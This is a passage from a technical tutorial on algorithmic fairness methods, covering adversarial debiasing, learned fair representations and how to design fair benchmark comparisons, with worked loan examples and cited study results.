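
### Why training is unstable

Ordinary training minimises a fixed loss, but here each model's update changes the other's loss, which can prevent convergence. Suppose each model has one weight, w for the predictor and u for the adversary, and the adversary's loss is w × u. With the predictor's own loss ignored, α set to 1 and a learning rate of η, each step changes w to w + ηu and u to u − ηw. The squared distance from the balance point at (0, 0) grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step, so the weights circle that point and drift outwards. Over 100 steps, the distance increases by 64% with a learning rate of 0.1 and by only 0.5% with a rate of 0.01. Training never converges in this example, even though the loss meets the theorem's convexity and concavity conditions.

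Real models behave similarly. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) reports that classifiers trained with Zhang and colleagues' method tend to jump between local minima. Zhang and colleagues call the method "often touchy" and warn that it diverges quickly with the wrong settings.

*Adversarial Mitigation*, in the user guide of Fairlearn, another Python toolkit, describes a model trained on Adult for statistical parity with mostly default settings. The model predicts a high income for 51.5% of men and 2.1% of women, an SPD of −0.49. This is far worse than the −0.17 of Zhang and colleagues' model without debiasing. After tuning, SPD is +0.13, so the model predicts a high income more often for women than for men. Nearly the same tuned code gives −0.03 in Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*.

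The toolkit's developers name three common problems. The weights can diverge. An adversary that learns much faster than the predictor can leave the predictor with gradients too small to learn from. The predictor can also collapse into giving almost everyone the same output, which closes all three gaps only because the outputs barely differ. Fairlearn's tuned example therefore requires a selection rate between 0.01 and 0.99 before it stops training, as well as an accuracy above 0.8 and a parity gap below 0.03. The stopping point matters a great deal because the overall selection rate in that example went from 0.60 to 0.05 between two checks 50 steps apart.

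Researchers have not agreed on a setting for α. Zhang and colleagues increased it during training, but de Lima, Ricarte and Siebra, in *Assessing Fair Machine Learning Strategies Through a Fairness-Utility Trade-off Metric*, got better results on the same dataset by decreasing it towards zero. In a recommender system, *When Popularity Fails* (2026) found that an adversary weight of 0.001 worked best and that 0.1 made training unstable. A value that works well for one task may not suit another, because α multiplies a gradient whose size depends on the data and on both models. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, found a related form of adversarial debiasing hard to control through this setting.

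Fairlearn recommends a low learning rate that falls during training, frequent checks and, for some tabular datasets, networks with a single hidden layer. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) first trains the classifier and the adversary separately, then adjusts the adversary's weight automatically during joint training. These measures can make training steadier, but they add choices that a developer has to test.

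### What a weak adversary misses

An adversary that is too simple may fail to identify the group even when the scores still contain information about it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a linear adversary can remove only linear relationships. Suppose everyone in the privileged group has a score of 0.5, while half of the unprivileged group has 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The mean score is 0.5 in both groups, so a linear adversary finds no difference between them. But at a cut-off of 0.6, the lender would approve half of the unprivileged group and nobody in the privileged group, which gives an SPD of +0.50.

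The adversary in the Adult experiment would miss this pattern too, because its transformation treats scores above and below 0.5 symmetrically. It also focuses on that cut-off, so if a lender later changes the cut-off, gaps may appear that the adversary was barely trained to detect. The lender should therefore measure the gaps again after such a change. A more complex adversary can find more patterns, but it is more likely to learn faster than the predictor and destabilise training.

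### Random variation between runs

Unlike reweighing, adversarial debiasing starts from random model weights and trains on records in random batches, so two runs on the same data can produce different models.

The source code of AIF360 version 0.2.3 shows several causes of this variation. The program starts from random weights and randomly switches off a fifth of the hidden units at each training step. It also draws the people for each pass through the data with replacement, so an average pass leaves out about 37% of them. Setting the "seed" alone does not make results repeatable, because it fixes only the draws of people, not the starting weights or the choice of hidden units.

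### What AIF360's version optimizes

In the same code, the adversary receives the predictor's log-odds and the true label, as equalized odds requires, and uses the formula from the Adult experiment. The documentation is less clear. The reference page for AIF360's newer interface describes an adversary that determines the protected attribute "from the predictions" and does not mention the label there. Others have read the method as targeting statistical parity. *BiMi Sheets* lists statistical parity as its goal in version 0.6.1, and Orange Data Mining's *fairness, adversarial debiasing* describes the toolkit's implementation as focusing on statistical parity difference and disparate impact. Anyone running a comparison should check the code of their installed version.

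The measures that suit the method depend on the adversary. AOD, or preferably the average of absolute differences, measures roughly what the equalized-odds adversary is meant to reduce. EOD covers only half of that goal, so an adversary trained only on people with the favourable label might reach a small EOD while losing less accuracy.

SPD is a poor test of this version, because a lender's model could fully meet the fairness criterion this version trains for and still have unequal selection rates. Reweighing aims at equal selection rates, so ranking the two methods by SPD favours reweighing, while using AOD favours adversarial debiasing.

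A study that uses AIF360's defaults tests a different configuration from the one that nearly closed the gaps on Adult, so a poor average odds difference (AOD) does not necessarily count against the original method either. AIF360 keeps α at 0.1 by default and lowers the learning rate gradually, whereas Zhang and colleagues raised α and cut the learning rate much faster. AIF360's predictor is also a neural network with 200 hidden units, while theirs was a logistic regression. Studies of statistical parity can use Fairlearn, which lets users choose between that goal and equalized odds.

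## Learned fair representations: recoding people to hide their group

Learned fair representations (LFR) replace people's features with a code that should hide their group but keep other information. Reweighing and adversarial debiasing leave the features unchanged. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) designed LFR for two parties. An impartial party, such as a regulator, would build the code, and vendors such as banks would train their own classifiers on it without seeing the original features. If the code carried no information about group, decisions based on it would satisfy statistical parity whichever classifier a bank chose.

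### Prototypes and a loss with three parts

LFR describes people by how close they are to a few prototypes, which are points in the same feature space as the people themselves. The probability that person x belongs to prototype k is a softmax over distances:

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

Here v_k is the position of prototype k. The distance d(x, v_k) is the sum of α_i (x_i − v_ki)² over all features i, where α_i is the weight of feature i. The code for person n is the list of probabilities M_n1, …, M_nK, which add up to 1. Each prototype also has a value w_k between 0 and 1, its estimated chance of the favourable label. The person's score is the average of these values weighted by the probabilities, ŷ_n = Σ_k M_nk w_k.

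Training looks for the positions, feature weights and values w_k that minimise

L = a_z L_z + a_x L_x + a_y L_y

- The parity term, L_z = Σ_k |mean of M_nk in the unprivileged group − mean of M_nk in the privileged group|, is zero when both groups use every prototype equally on average.
- The reconstruction term, L_x = Σ_n ‖x_n − x̂_n‖² with x̂_n = Σ_k M_nk v_k, measures how badly the code reproduces the original features.
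- The prediction term, L_y = −Σ_n [y_n ln ŷ_n + (1 − y_n) ln(1 − ŷ_n)], is the usual cross-entropy loss for the label.

The developer sets the strengths a_z, a_x and a_y. Zemel and colleagues fixed a_x at 0.01 and tried values from 0.1 to 10 for a_y and a_z, as well as zero for a_z. In their formulas, L_x and L_y are sums over people but L_z is not, so the same strengths give parity less influence in a larger dataset. Averaging L_x and L_y over people instead of summing them avoids this.

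### An example with two prototypes

Suppose a lender knows only whether applicants have high savings (1) or low savings (0), and whether they live in the north (1) or south (0) of a city. The privileged and unprivileged groups are the same size, and half of each has high savings. High savers repay 80% of the time and low savers 20%, regardless of group or district. In the privileged group, 80% live in the north, compared with 20% in the unprivileged group. Savings and district are unrelated within each group.

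If one prototype is at low savings and the other at high savings, both halfway between north and south, the district adds the same amount to a person's distance from each prototype and cancels out. If each feature has a weight of 2, a high saver belongs to the high-savings prototype with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. With w = 0.9 for that prototype and 0.1 for the other, the high saver's score is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.80. The table compares this choice with two prototypes that differ in district instead.

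| | Prototypes differ in savings | Prototypes differ in district |
|---|---|---|
| Average use of the second prototype, privileged | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average use of the second prototype, unprivileged | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Parity term | 0 | 0.91 |
| Reconstruction error per person | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Prediction loss per person | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Prototypes based on savings are better for both parity and prediction, so LFR would use them and drop the district, which reveals the group but doesn't help predict repayment.

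The earlier loan example, in which the lender knows only a credit score, is harder. If the low, middle and high scores are coded as 0, 1 and 2, and the prototypes are at 0 and 2 with a feature weight of 1, the privileged group uses the high prototype 69% of the time and the unprivileged group 31%, so the parity term is 0.77. When both groups have the same feature weight, the term reaches zero only if the two prototypes coincide or the weight is zero. Everyone then has the same code, and no classifier trained on it can be more than 50% accurate. Too strong a parity term can remove the information that predicts the label, and in some later experiments on Adult, LFR gave almost nobody the favourable label.

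### Why LFR was expected to serve both kinds of fairness

The argument for group fairness is that groups with the same average use of each prototype have the same average score, because a group's average score is the sum of each w_k times the group's average use of prototype k.

For individual fairness, Zemel and colleagues relied on a smooth mapping, which gives people with similar features similar codes and therefore similar scores. The reconstruction term also pushes the code to preserve differences between people. Dwork and colleagues had earlier required someone to supply a similarity metric, and had not explained how to encode people outside the original data. LFR learns the feature weights of its own distance, and its formula can encode new people too.

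Neither argument is complete. Equal average scores do not ensure equal selection rates. In the previous section, the scores from which a linear adversary could not predict group had the same mean in both groups but an SPD of +0.50.

The smoothness argument for individual fairness holds only within a group, because the full version of LFR learns a separate set of feature weights for each group. Zemel and colleagues wanted to allow for qualities that mean different things in different communities. Success at university might go with good grades in economics in one community and with excellence in sports in another. But separate weights can also give different scores to people who differ only in their group. If savings had a weight of 2 in one group and 0.5 in the other, two high savers from the same district, one in each group, would have scores of 0.80 and 0.60.

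### The consistency score and the original results

To measure individual fairness, Zemel and colleagues compared each person's prediction with those of the k people whose features are closest:

Consistency = 1 − (1/N) Σ_n |ŷ_n − (1/k) Σ_j ŷ_j|, where j runs over the k nearest neighbours of person n

An approved applicant with four approved neighbours out of five adds 0.2 to the sum. A score of 1 means that everyone's prediction equals the average of their neighbours' predictions. The formula printed in the paper misplaces the factor 1/k, so it subtracts the neighbours' total instead of their average. With k = 5 and everyone approved, the printed formula would give 0.2 instead of 1, so implementations need the corrected version.

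A model that rejects everyone has a perfect consistency of 1, so the score means little without accuracy and selection rates. The score also depends on who counts as a neighbour. Neighbours are chosen by distance in the original feature space, where an irrelevant feature can make two equally creditworthy people seem far apart.

The experiments used German Credit with age as the protected attribute, Adult with sex, and the records of 147,473 patients split at age 65. The outcome for the patients was any hospital stay in a given year. Zemel and colleagues compared LFR with ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with a fairness penalty, and naive Bayes classifiers trained on altered labels. They chose settings on validation data, either to minimize the gap between the groups' average predictions or to maximize accuracy minus that gap. LFR reached very small gaps with fairly high accuracy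 on all three datasets. Among models chosen for the smallest gap, it also had the highest consistency on each dataset. The paper shows these comparisons only as bar charts.

Zemel and colleagues report that, in the codes for the Adult test data, the two groups' average use of any prototype differed by at most 0.0027. With ten prototypes, for example, the gap in average scores could then be at most 0.0135. In a transfer test, they trained LFR on Adult without the age column and then used the codes to classify people by age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with a linear model trained on the original features, and the gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller.

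### How a later model can recover the group

Neither the transfer test nor the paper's direct attempt to predict group membership from the codes was demanding, because both used linear models. If both groups use every prototype equally on average, any linear function of the codes has the same average in both groups, so a linear model, like a linear adversary, can miss other differences between the groups' codes.

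In a harder test, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024, *10 Years of Fair Representations*) trained eight methods, including LFR, on six datasets. They then used automated machine learning, which searches over many kinds of models and settings, to try to predict the group from each code. They fitted about 225,000 models and ran 110,000 automated searches. For LFR and the other methods with deterministic, unrounded codes, the search predicted the group well above chance at many or all strengths of the fairness term. For codes that involved random draws or coarse rounding, its predictions were close to chance at high strengths.

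In information-theoretic terms, if different people always have different codes, the code only relabels the features, and a sufficiently flexible model can recover whatever the features revealed. Moving two groups' codes closer together makes the group harder to predict in practice but doesn't remove the information. Cerrato and colleagues prove this for deterministic neural networks with one-to-one activation functions and unlimited numerical precision. Real computers round numbers, and some common activation functions merge different inputs, so the theorem explains the risk but doesn't prove that every such code leaks.

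LFR could avoid the leak by releasing one randomly drawn prototype per person instead of the list of probabilities. Equal average use would then hide the group completely. But in the savings example, 12% of high savers would draw the low-savings prototype, so two identical applicants could get different decisions by chance.

These methods can still make the decisions look fair. When group and label are correlated, a weak classifier has small gaps between groups simply because it predicts the label badly. Small gaps in one classifier's decisions therefore do not prove that the code is safe for others to use.

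### Adversarial and variational codes

Later methods replaced prototypes with neural networks. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder against an adversary that predicts the group from the code. Zhang and colleagues' adversary receives only the score of one classifier. An adversary that uses the code can also protect against unfairness in classifiers trained later, and Madras and colleagues show how its objective limits that unfairness.

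In a simple version of the limit, for two groups of equal size, no decision rule that uses only the code can have an SPD larger than 2q − 1 in either direction, where q is the probability that the best possible adversary guesses the group correctly. In the loan example, that adversary can guess the group from the credit score 70% of the time, so the limit is 0.40, and the lender's SPD of −0.40 reaches it. The limit is valid only if q comes from the best possible adversary. If the lender used a weak one that was right only 55% of the time, the lender would wrongly conclude that no gap could exceed 0.10. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* (2021) derives a similar limit from the mutual information between code and group, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

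Variational methods add noise instead. In the variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues, an encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each person and draws the code at random from that distribution. A decoder reconstructs the features from the code and the person's group. Because the decoder receives the group separately, the code does not need to contain it, and a penalty on differences between the groups' codes helps reduce any group information that remains. Suppose one group's codes centre on 0 and the other's on 1. The best guess of a person's group from their code is right 98% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.25, and 69% of the time if it is 1. However, the added noise blurs useful differences of the same size just as much.

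In 2021, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues tested two adversarial methods and one variational method with about 3,000 models in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*. They froze each trained encoder and fitted a new classifier to predict the protected attribute from its codes. In many cases, the attribute was easier to predict from these codes than from those of ordinary networks, even though the decisions were fairer. They suspect that the fairness came mainly from loss functions that balance the groups. On the Adult dataset, however, where age was one of 112 features, the methods removed the attribute fairly easily.

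*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) applies the adversarial idea to tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on many tables and then predict labels in a new table from a set of labelled examples, without further training. It adds an adversary through a gradient reversal layer, which multiplies the adversary's gradient by −1 before it reaches the encoder. One backward pass therefore makes the adversary better at predicting the group and the encoder better at hiding it. During training, a randomly chosen column serves as the protected attribute in each table, so a user can later choose any attribute to protect.

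Averaged over 120 tasks from US census surveys, the group gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than those of the most accurate foundation model, and accuracy was 2% to 11% lower. On income data from Alabama, an ordinary boosted-tree classifier also achieved better combinations of accuracy and fairness with the codes than with LFR.

Kenfack and colleagues also tested how well a new model could predict the protected attribute. They used the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is pure guessing. The AUC was 0.783 for the original features and 0.542 for the codes with the strongest fairness setting. A much milder setting kept most of the information about the label, with an AUC of 0.805 against 0.834 for the original features, so the 0.542 and the 0.805 come from different models. A wider search like that of Cerrato and colleagues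 might also recover more information about the group.

### What happens when outcome rates differ or change

Even a code that hides the group perfectly may not be desirable. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals. Marginal invariance, the goal of LFR, requires codes to have the same distribution in each group, which implies statistical parity. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same label, such as those who would repay, and implies equalized odds.

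When outcome rates differ between the two groups, marginal invariance limits accuracy just as statistical parity does, as described earlier. The groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their outcome rates, and that error may fall entirely on one group.

Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To widen the difference in outcome rates, they removed half of the positive cases from the group with fewer. The table shows results for an ordinary model, one with marginal invariance and one with class-conditional invariance, in that order.

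| Dataset | AUC | Selection rate gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
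| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |

Marginal invariance nearly closed the gap in selection rates everywhere, but it widened the equalized odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets. It narrowed the equalized odds gap on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, so it does not always widen that gap when the ordinary model starts out with unequal error rates. Class-conditional invariance reduced accuracy only slightly, and it narrowed the equalized odds gap everywhere except on Communities and Crime, where one subgroup had fewer than 80 records. Every code still contained some information about the group.

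The two goals also respond differently when outcome rates change after training. In the savings example, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have high savings in both groups, and both groups repay half the time, so a lender that approves high savers has no gap. If the unprivileged group's repayment rate then drops to 0.30, while repayers and defaulters keep the same savings as before, the lender approves 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 38% of that group and still 50% of the privileged group. SPD is −0.12, but the true and false positive rates remain equal across groups.

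Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on data with equal outcome rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal rates. With marginal invariance, the gap in selection rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional invariance, it grew from 0.01 to 0.32, but the equalized odds gap stayed small, falling from 0.05 to 0.03. This agrees with *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021), which proves that no code can guarantee statistical parity for every classifier in every population. A regulator would have to recheck a code whenever the population changed.

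Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance. Their argument is strongest in medicine, where a disease may really be more common in one group. It is weaker if the labels reflect discrimination, because equalized odds is measured against those labels. Both forms of invariance can conflict with individual fairness. If a disease is more severe in one group, aligning the codes may require giving different codes to equally ill patients from different groups.

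### Hiding the group only from the predictions

In January 2026, Sohn, Lin and Song argued in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* that a code need not hide the group in every respect. They measure dependence by the strongest correlation that any function of the data can have with any function of the protected attribute. A prediction is a function of the data, so it can never depend on the group more than the data do. In the savings example, the district has a correlation of 0.6 with group, but the decision to approve high savers has a correlation of zero. Removing the district would make the data look fairer without changing any decision.

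Their method therefore penalises only the dependence between the group and the predictions of an auxiliary classifier. It changes the features, and if necessary the labels, within limits that the developer sets. They trained five kinds of classifier on altered data from Adult and two census tasks. These generally achieved slightly better combinations of accuracy and parity than classifiers trained using four other preprocessing methods, which did not include LFR. Reweighing, one of the four, did well with boosted trees but worse with the other classifiers.

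In-processing methods, which optimise the final classifier directly, did slightly better still. Sohn and colleagues prove guarantees for their own method by assuming that a small change in a person's features changes the prediction only slightly. Tree-based models violate this assumption, and accuracy and fairness generally varied less between classifiers when the boosted trees were left out.

Sohn and colleagues still see a role for preprocessing in older systems that nobody can retrain, and for organisations that share data with users who may not care about fairness. The organisation needs to know each new person's group to transform the features, as does a user of LFR with separate feature weights. Cerrato and colleagues also see data sharing as the only distinctive advantage of fair codes. For a single classifier, they recommend simpler methods, such as postprocessing where the law allows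 the use of group membership. Recipients of shared data can train any model they like, so a code that hides the group only from a linear model is least adequate for data sharing.

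## How to set up a comparison that gives each method a fair test

Reweighing, adversarial debiasing and LFR aim to close different fairness gaps, work with different learners and have different numbers of settings. A careless comparison can therefore rank the learners or the tuning instead of the methods. An experimenter has to choose, in roughly this order, the task and data, the base learner, the gap to close, the amount of tuning, the number of data splits and a way to report variation.

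### Task and data

Two studies that both use the Adult dataset may prepare it differently, because researchers must choose how to handle missing values, how to turn categories into numbers, and whether race should have two values or several. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) points out that earlier researchers often built these choices into the code for their own method, which made it hard to compare with others. In the study's tests, one preprocessing method followed by a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, was consistently more accurate when the protected attribute had only two values. According to *FairPrep* (2019), data cleaning can also change how well a fairness method works. Preparing the data once and giving every method the same version keeps these differences out of the comparison.

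Merging groups can hide most of a gap. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark of ten fairness methods, measured how far each group's average score lay from the overall average. For an ordinary model that predicts health insurance coverage, the largest deviation was 5% with people split into two groups, 17% with sex, age and race considered separately, and 48% with combinations of the three.

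The task also needs a meaningful gap between groups before any fairness method is applied, because without one the comparison can't separate good methods from bad ones. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found two US census tasks without such a gap, where the most accurate models had error rates that differed by less than 0.01 between white and Black people.

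If the labels are biased, a method that corrects them can appear less accurate. Defrance and De Bie's team tested this using data on 856 school students, which include both people's guesses about each student's results and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. Methods that did better against the guesses did worse against the actual results. This is one small dataset, and actual school results may be biased too, but few datasets allow this check.

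### Base learner

AIF360's adversarial debiasing trains a neural network, while reweighing works with any learner that accepts sample weights. If a study compares that network with a reweighed logistic regression, a difference of two percentage points in accuracy may come entirely from the choice of learner.

Each method needs its own baseline model. For adversarial debiasing, the baseline is the same network trained without the adversary; for reweighing, the same learner trained without weights; and for learned fair representations (LFR), the same classifier trained on the original features. Also testing reweighing and LFR with a similar neural network makes the comparison more direct.

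The learners should also have the same access to the protected attribute. In the loan example, reweighing removed all of the SPD when the model's inputs included each applicant's group and none of it when they did not. A study that gave the attribute to only one method would mostly measure the effect of having that information.

### Target gap

An experimenter who chooses among SPD, EOD and AOD after seeing the results can make almost any method win. It is better to choose the metric in advance, based on what the predictions will be used for, and to state how large a gap is acceptable. Defrance and colleagues set several limits on the gap and report the best performance each method achieves within each limit. If a method never meets a limit, they report no result for it at that limit, however accurate it is.

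A method that can be trained to reduce the fairness gap being measured has an advantage over one that can't. Defrance and colleagues consider two methods comparable only on the goals they share. Since AIF360's adversarial debiasing aims at equalized odds, a study of selection rates should also include an adversary trained for statistical parity. Friedler and colleagues found that many fairness measures are strongly correlated, which suggests that the choice of measure often matters little. But on the Adult dataset, Parikh and colleagues' codes nearly closed the gap in selection rates while widening the equalized odds gap.

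Whether the study measures scores or decisions also affects the results. Error Parity, one of the ten methods in *ABCFair*, sets a separate threshold for each group and returns yes-or-no decisions. Its AUC, which measures how well the output ranks people, was at most about 0.70, against 0.81 for the ordinary model, because decisions sort people into only two blocks. But under the strictest fairness limit for several attributes at once, its decisions were 77.5% accurate, against 78.8% for the ordinary model, which did not meet the limit. Only one other method met it, with an accuracy of 49.6%. SPD, EOD and AOD measure decisions, so a comparison based on them should use decisions throughout.

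### Tuning budget

*FairPrep* attributes much of the variability in earlier results to a lack of hyperparameter tuning, the search for good training settings. In the Fairlearn example described earlier, tuning reversed which sex adversarial debiasing favoured. Using default settings for every method favours reweighing, because it has no settings of its own to tune.

The simplest rule is to try the same number of settings for each method. Cruz and Hardt tried 50 random settings for every combination of learner and fairness method. Computing time can still differ between methods. Exponentiated gradient, one of the methods they tested, trains a series of models on reweighted data and took about ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees. They suggest that extra computing may partly explain why some fairness methods were more accurate on the test data than ordinary boosted trees.

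Experimenters should choose each method's settings on validation data, separate from the training and test data. If they try 50 settings and report the smallest gap on the test data, that result is partly due to luck. They should also use the same selection rule for every method, such as "the most accurate model with a statistical parity difference (SPD) between −0.05 and +0.05". Otherwise the study may compare a model tuned for accuracy with one tuned for fairness.

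In *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020) average performance over all score cut-offs and all strengths of the fairness method. They do the same for fairness, then combine the two averages with the harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low. This prevents a lucky cut-off from deciding the ranking. However, the average includes cut-offs at which nearly everyone gets the same decision, where any method has a small gap between groups. A lender that knows roughly how many loans it can make learns more from results at cut-offs that approve about that many.

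### Repeated splits

Researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test data. Friedler and colleagues used ten random splits, each with two thirds of the data for training, and found that fairness varied surprisingly widely from split to split. In a study with only one split, a method can therefore look best by chance.

Group gaps vary more than accuracy because they depend on fewer people. Suppose a test set of 300 contains 170 people in the privileged group who would repay a loan and 40 in the unprivileged group. If the true positive rate is really 0.85 in both groups, the standard error of EOD is

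√(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/170 + 1/40)) = 0.063

About one test set in twenty would then show a gap larger than 0.12 in either direction, even though no gap exists. Even the Adult test set in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, with 16,281 people, has only 590 high-earning women, so their original model's EOD of −0.082 has a margin of error of about 0.04.

All methods should use the same data splits, so that an experimenter can compare them within each split and no method is tested on harder data than the others. Adversarial debiasing also needs several runs per split, because its results vary from run to run.

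A significance test can help if it suits the design. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) used ten random splits and the Mann-Whitney U test, which treats two sets of results as independent and so ignores the pairing of results from the same split. The splits also depend on each other, since two random training sets that each contain 70% of the data share about 70% of their records. Ten splits therefore provide less evidence than ten new datasets would, and a small p-value can overstate that evidence.

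### Reporting variation

A mean over splits can hide large gaps. If a method has an SPD of +0.15 on half the splits and −0.15 on the other half, its mean SPD is zero, but every model it produced was unfair. Averaging absolute values reveals these gaps, but chance alone then produces an average above zero. In the example with 300 people, a model with no true gap would have an average absolute EOD of 0.05. Studies that report only absolute gaps, including both by Chen and colleagues, therefore make results on small datasets look less fair than they are. Plotting the signed gap for every split avoids both problems.

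Tables should also specify whether "±" means the standard deviation or the standard error. The standard deviation measures how much results vary between splits, while the standard error measures how precisely the study has estimated the mean. With ten independent results, the standard error is only about a third as large. A bank will use one model, not the average of ten, so the standard deviation is more useful for judging the gap it might get.

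### Trade-off curves and the Fairea baseline

Most fairness methods can produce a series of models, from accurate ones with a large gap to less accurate ones with a small gap. Plotting each model's accuracy against its gap gives a trade-off curve. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A model that no other available model dominates is Pareto-optimal, and these models form the Pareto frontier. Ranking two models on the frontier requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

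A curve still needs something to be compared with. Fairea, a benchmarking method from 2021, requires a fairness method to do better than random tampering with an ordinary model's predictions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the accuracy and the gap of the ordinary model on the test data.
2. Choose 10% of its predictions at random and replace them with the majority class, the more common label.
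3. Measure accuracy and the gap again, then repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, the steps that *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) describes.
4. Join the points to form the baseline.

Replacing 100% of the predictions with the majority class gives everyone the same decision, so the gap is zero and accuracy equals the majority class's share. Replacing a smaller share m reduces the expected SPD, EOD and AOD to 1 − m times their original values, and accuracy falls in proportion to m. The baseline is therefore a straight line, apart from random variation.

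In the version of the loan example where middle scorers repay 55% of the time, the lender's accuracy is 0.70 and its SPD is −0.40. Most applicants (52%) repay, so Fairea replaces predictions with approvals. Replacing half of the predictions reduces the gap to 0.20 and accuracy to 0.61. The baseline and the ordinary model divide the plot into five regions, which *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) names as follows. The examples are hypothetical models, some of which would need more information than the credit score.

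| Region | Accuracy | Gap | Example (accuracy, gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | Smaller | 0.72, 0.20 |
| Good | Lower, but above the baseline | Smaller | 0.65, 0.20 |
| Bad | Lower, and below the baseline | Smaller | 0.58, 0.20 |
| Inverted | Higher | Larger | 0.72, 0.45 |
| Lose-lose | Lower | Larger | 0.65, 0.45 |

Zhang and colleagues' adversarial debiasing falls in the "good" region on Adult. Its accuracy was 84.5%, while random replacement would have reduced accuracy to 82.0% for the same SPD, since 76.4% of the people in their test set have low incomes.

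Chen and colleagues used Fairea in their 2022 study to sort results into regions and to measure each result's distance from the baseline. The distance matters because counting results by region treats a tiny improvement the same as a large one. Suppose a "fairness method" only retrained the ordinary model with a new random seed. If accuracy and the fairness gap were each equally likely to improve or worsen, independently of each other, about a quarter of the runs would count as win-win.

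### A stronger baseline: group-specific thresholds

Random replacement is an easy baseline to beat. A lender that knows each applicant's group could keep its ordinary model and set a different threshold for each group. In the same loan example, the way to reduce SPD with the least loss of accuracy is to reject some of the privileged group's middle scorers, because they are the least certain to repay among those the lender approves. The table compares these group-specific thresholds with Fairea's baseline.

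| Absolute SPD | Accuracy, Fairea baseline | Accuracy, group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A method with an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.20 would count as "good" in Fairea, yet the thresholds dominate it.

Equalized odds is harder to reach because two error rates have to match. As a group's threshold moves, its false and true positive rates trace its ROC curve. The groups can have equal odds only at a point that both can reach, which may require some random decisions. In the original loan example, where middle scorers repay half the time, the lender would approve all high scorers, a random 11% of the privileged group's middle scorers and a random 89% of the unprivileged group's. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 0.32. If the lender accepted differences of up to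 0.10, it could avoid random decisions by approving no middle scorers in the privileged group and all of them in the unprivileged group.

### What Cruz and Hardt found

Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted the comparisons that led many researchers to assume postprocessing, which only adjusts decision thresholds, is inferior to methods that change the data or the training. Earlier studies usually made postprocessing equalise error rates exactly but let the other methods leave some difference, which preserved more of their accuracy. The studies also used different underlying models for different methods, so a method could score better because of its model rather than its approach to fairness.

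To correct the first error, Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted difference in error rates between groups. To correct the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and resets its threshold for each group to maximise accuracy alone. The result shows how accurate decisions based on the model's scores could be. An experimenter can then compare the unprocessed model with an ordinary one, or apply new thresholds to both and compare them at the same difference in error rates. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 would repay in every group. The same threshold is then best for all groups, so unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model with such scores.

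Cruz and Hardt used six datasets. Five come from the American Community Survey and concern income, employment, health insurance, commuting time and moving house, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each. They used each of these once with four racial groups and once with two, which makes 10 tasks. The sixth dataset, a survey of medical care with 49,075 records, brings the total to 11. They left out COMPAS and German Credit because of problems with their data.

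The researchers trained 1,000 models for each task, 11,000 in all. They used four ordinary learners (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) and five fairness methods, including LFR, in 20 combinations with 50 settings each. On the validation data, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate one and computed its best thresholds for each permitted gap between groups, in steps of 0.01. They then compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

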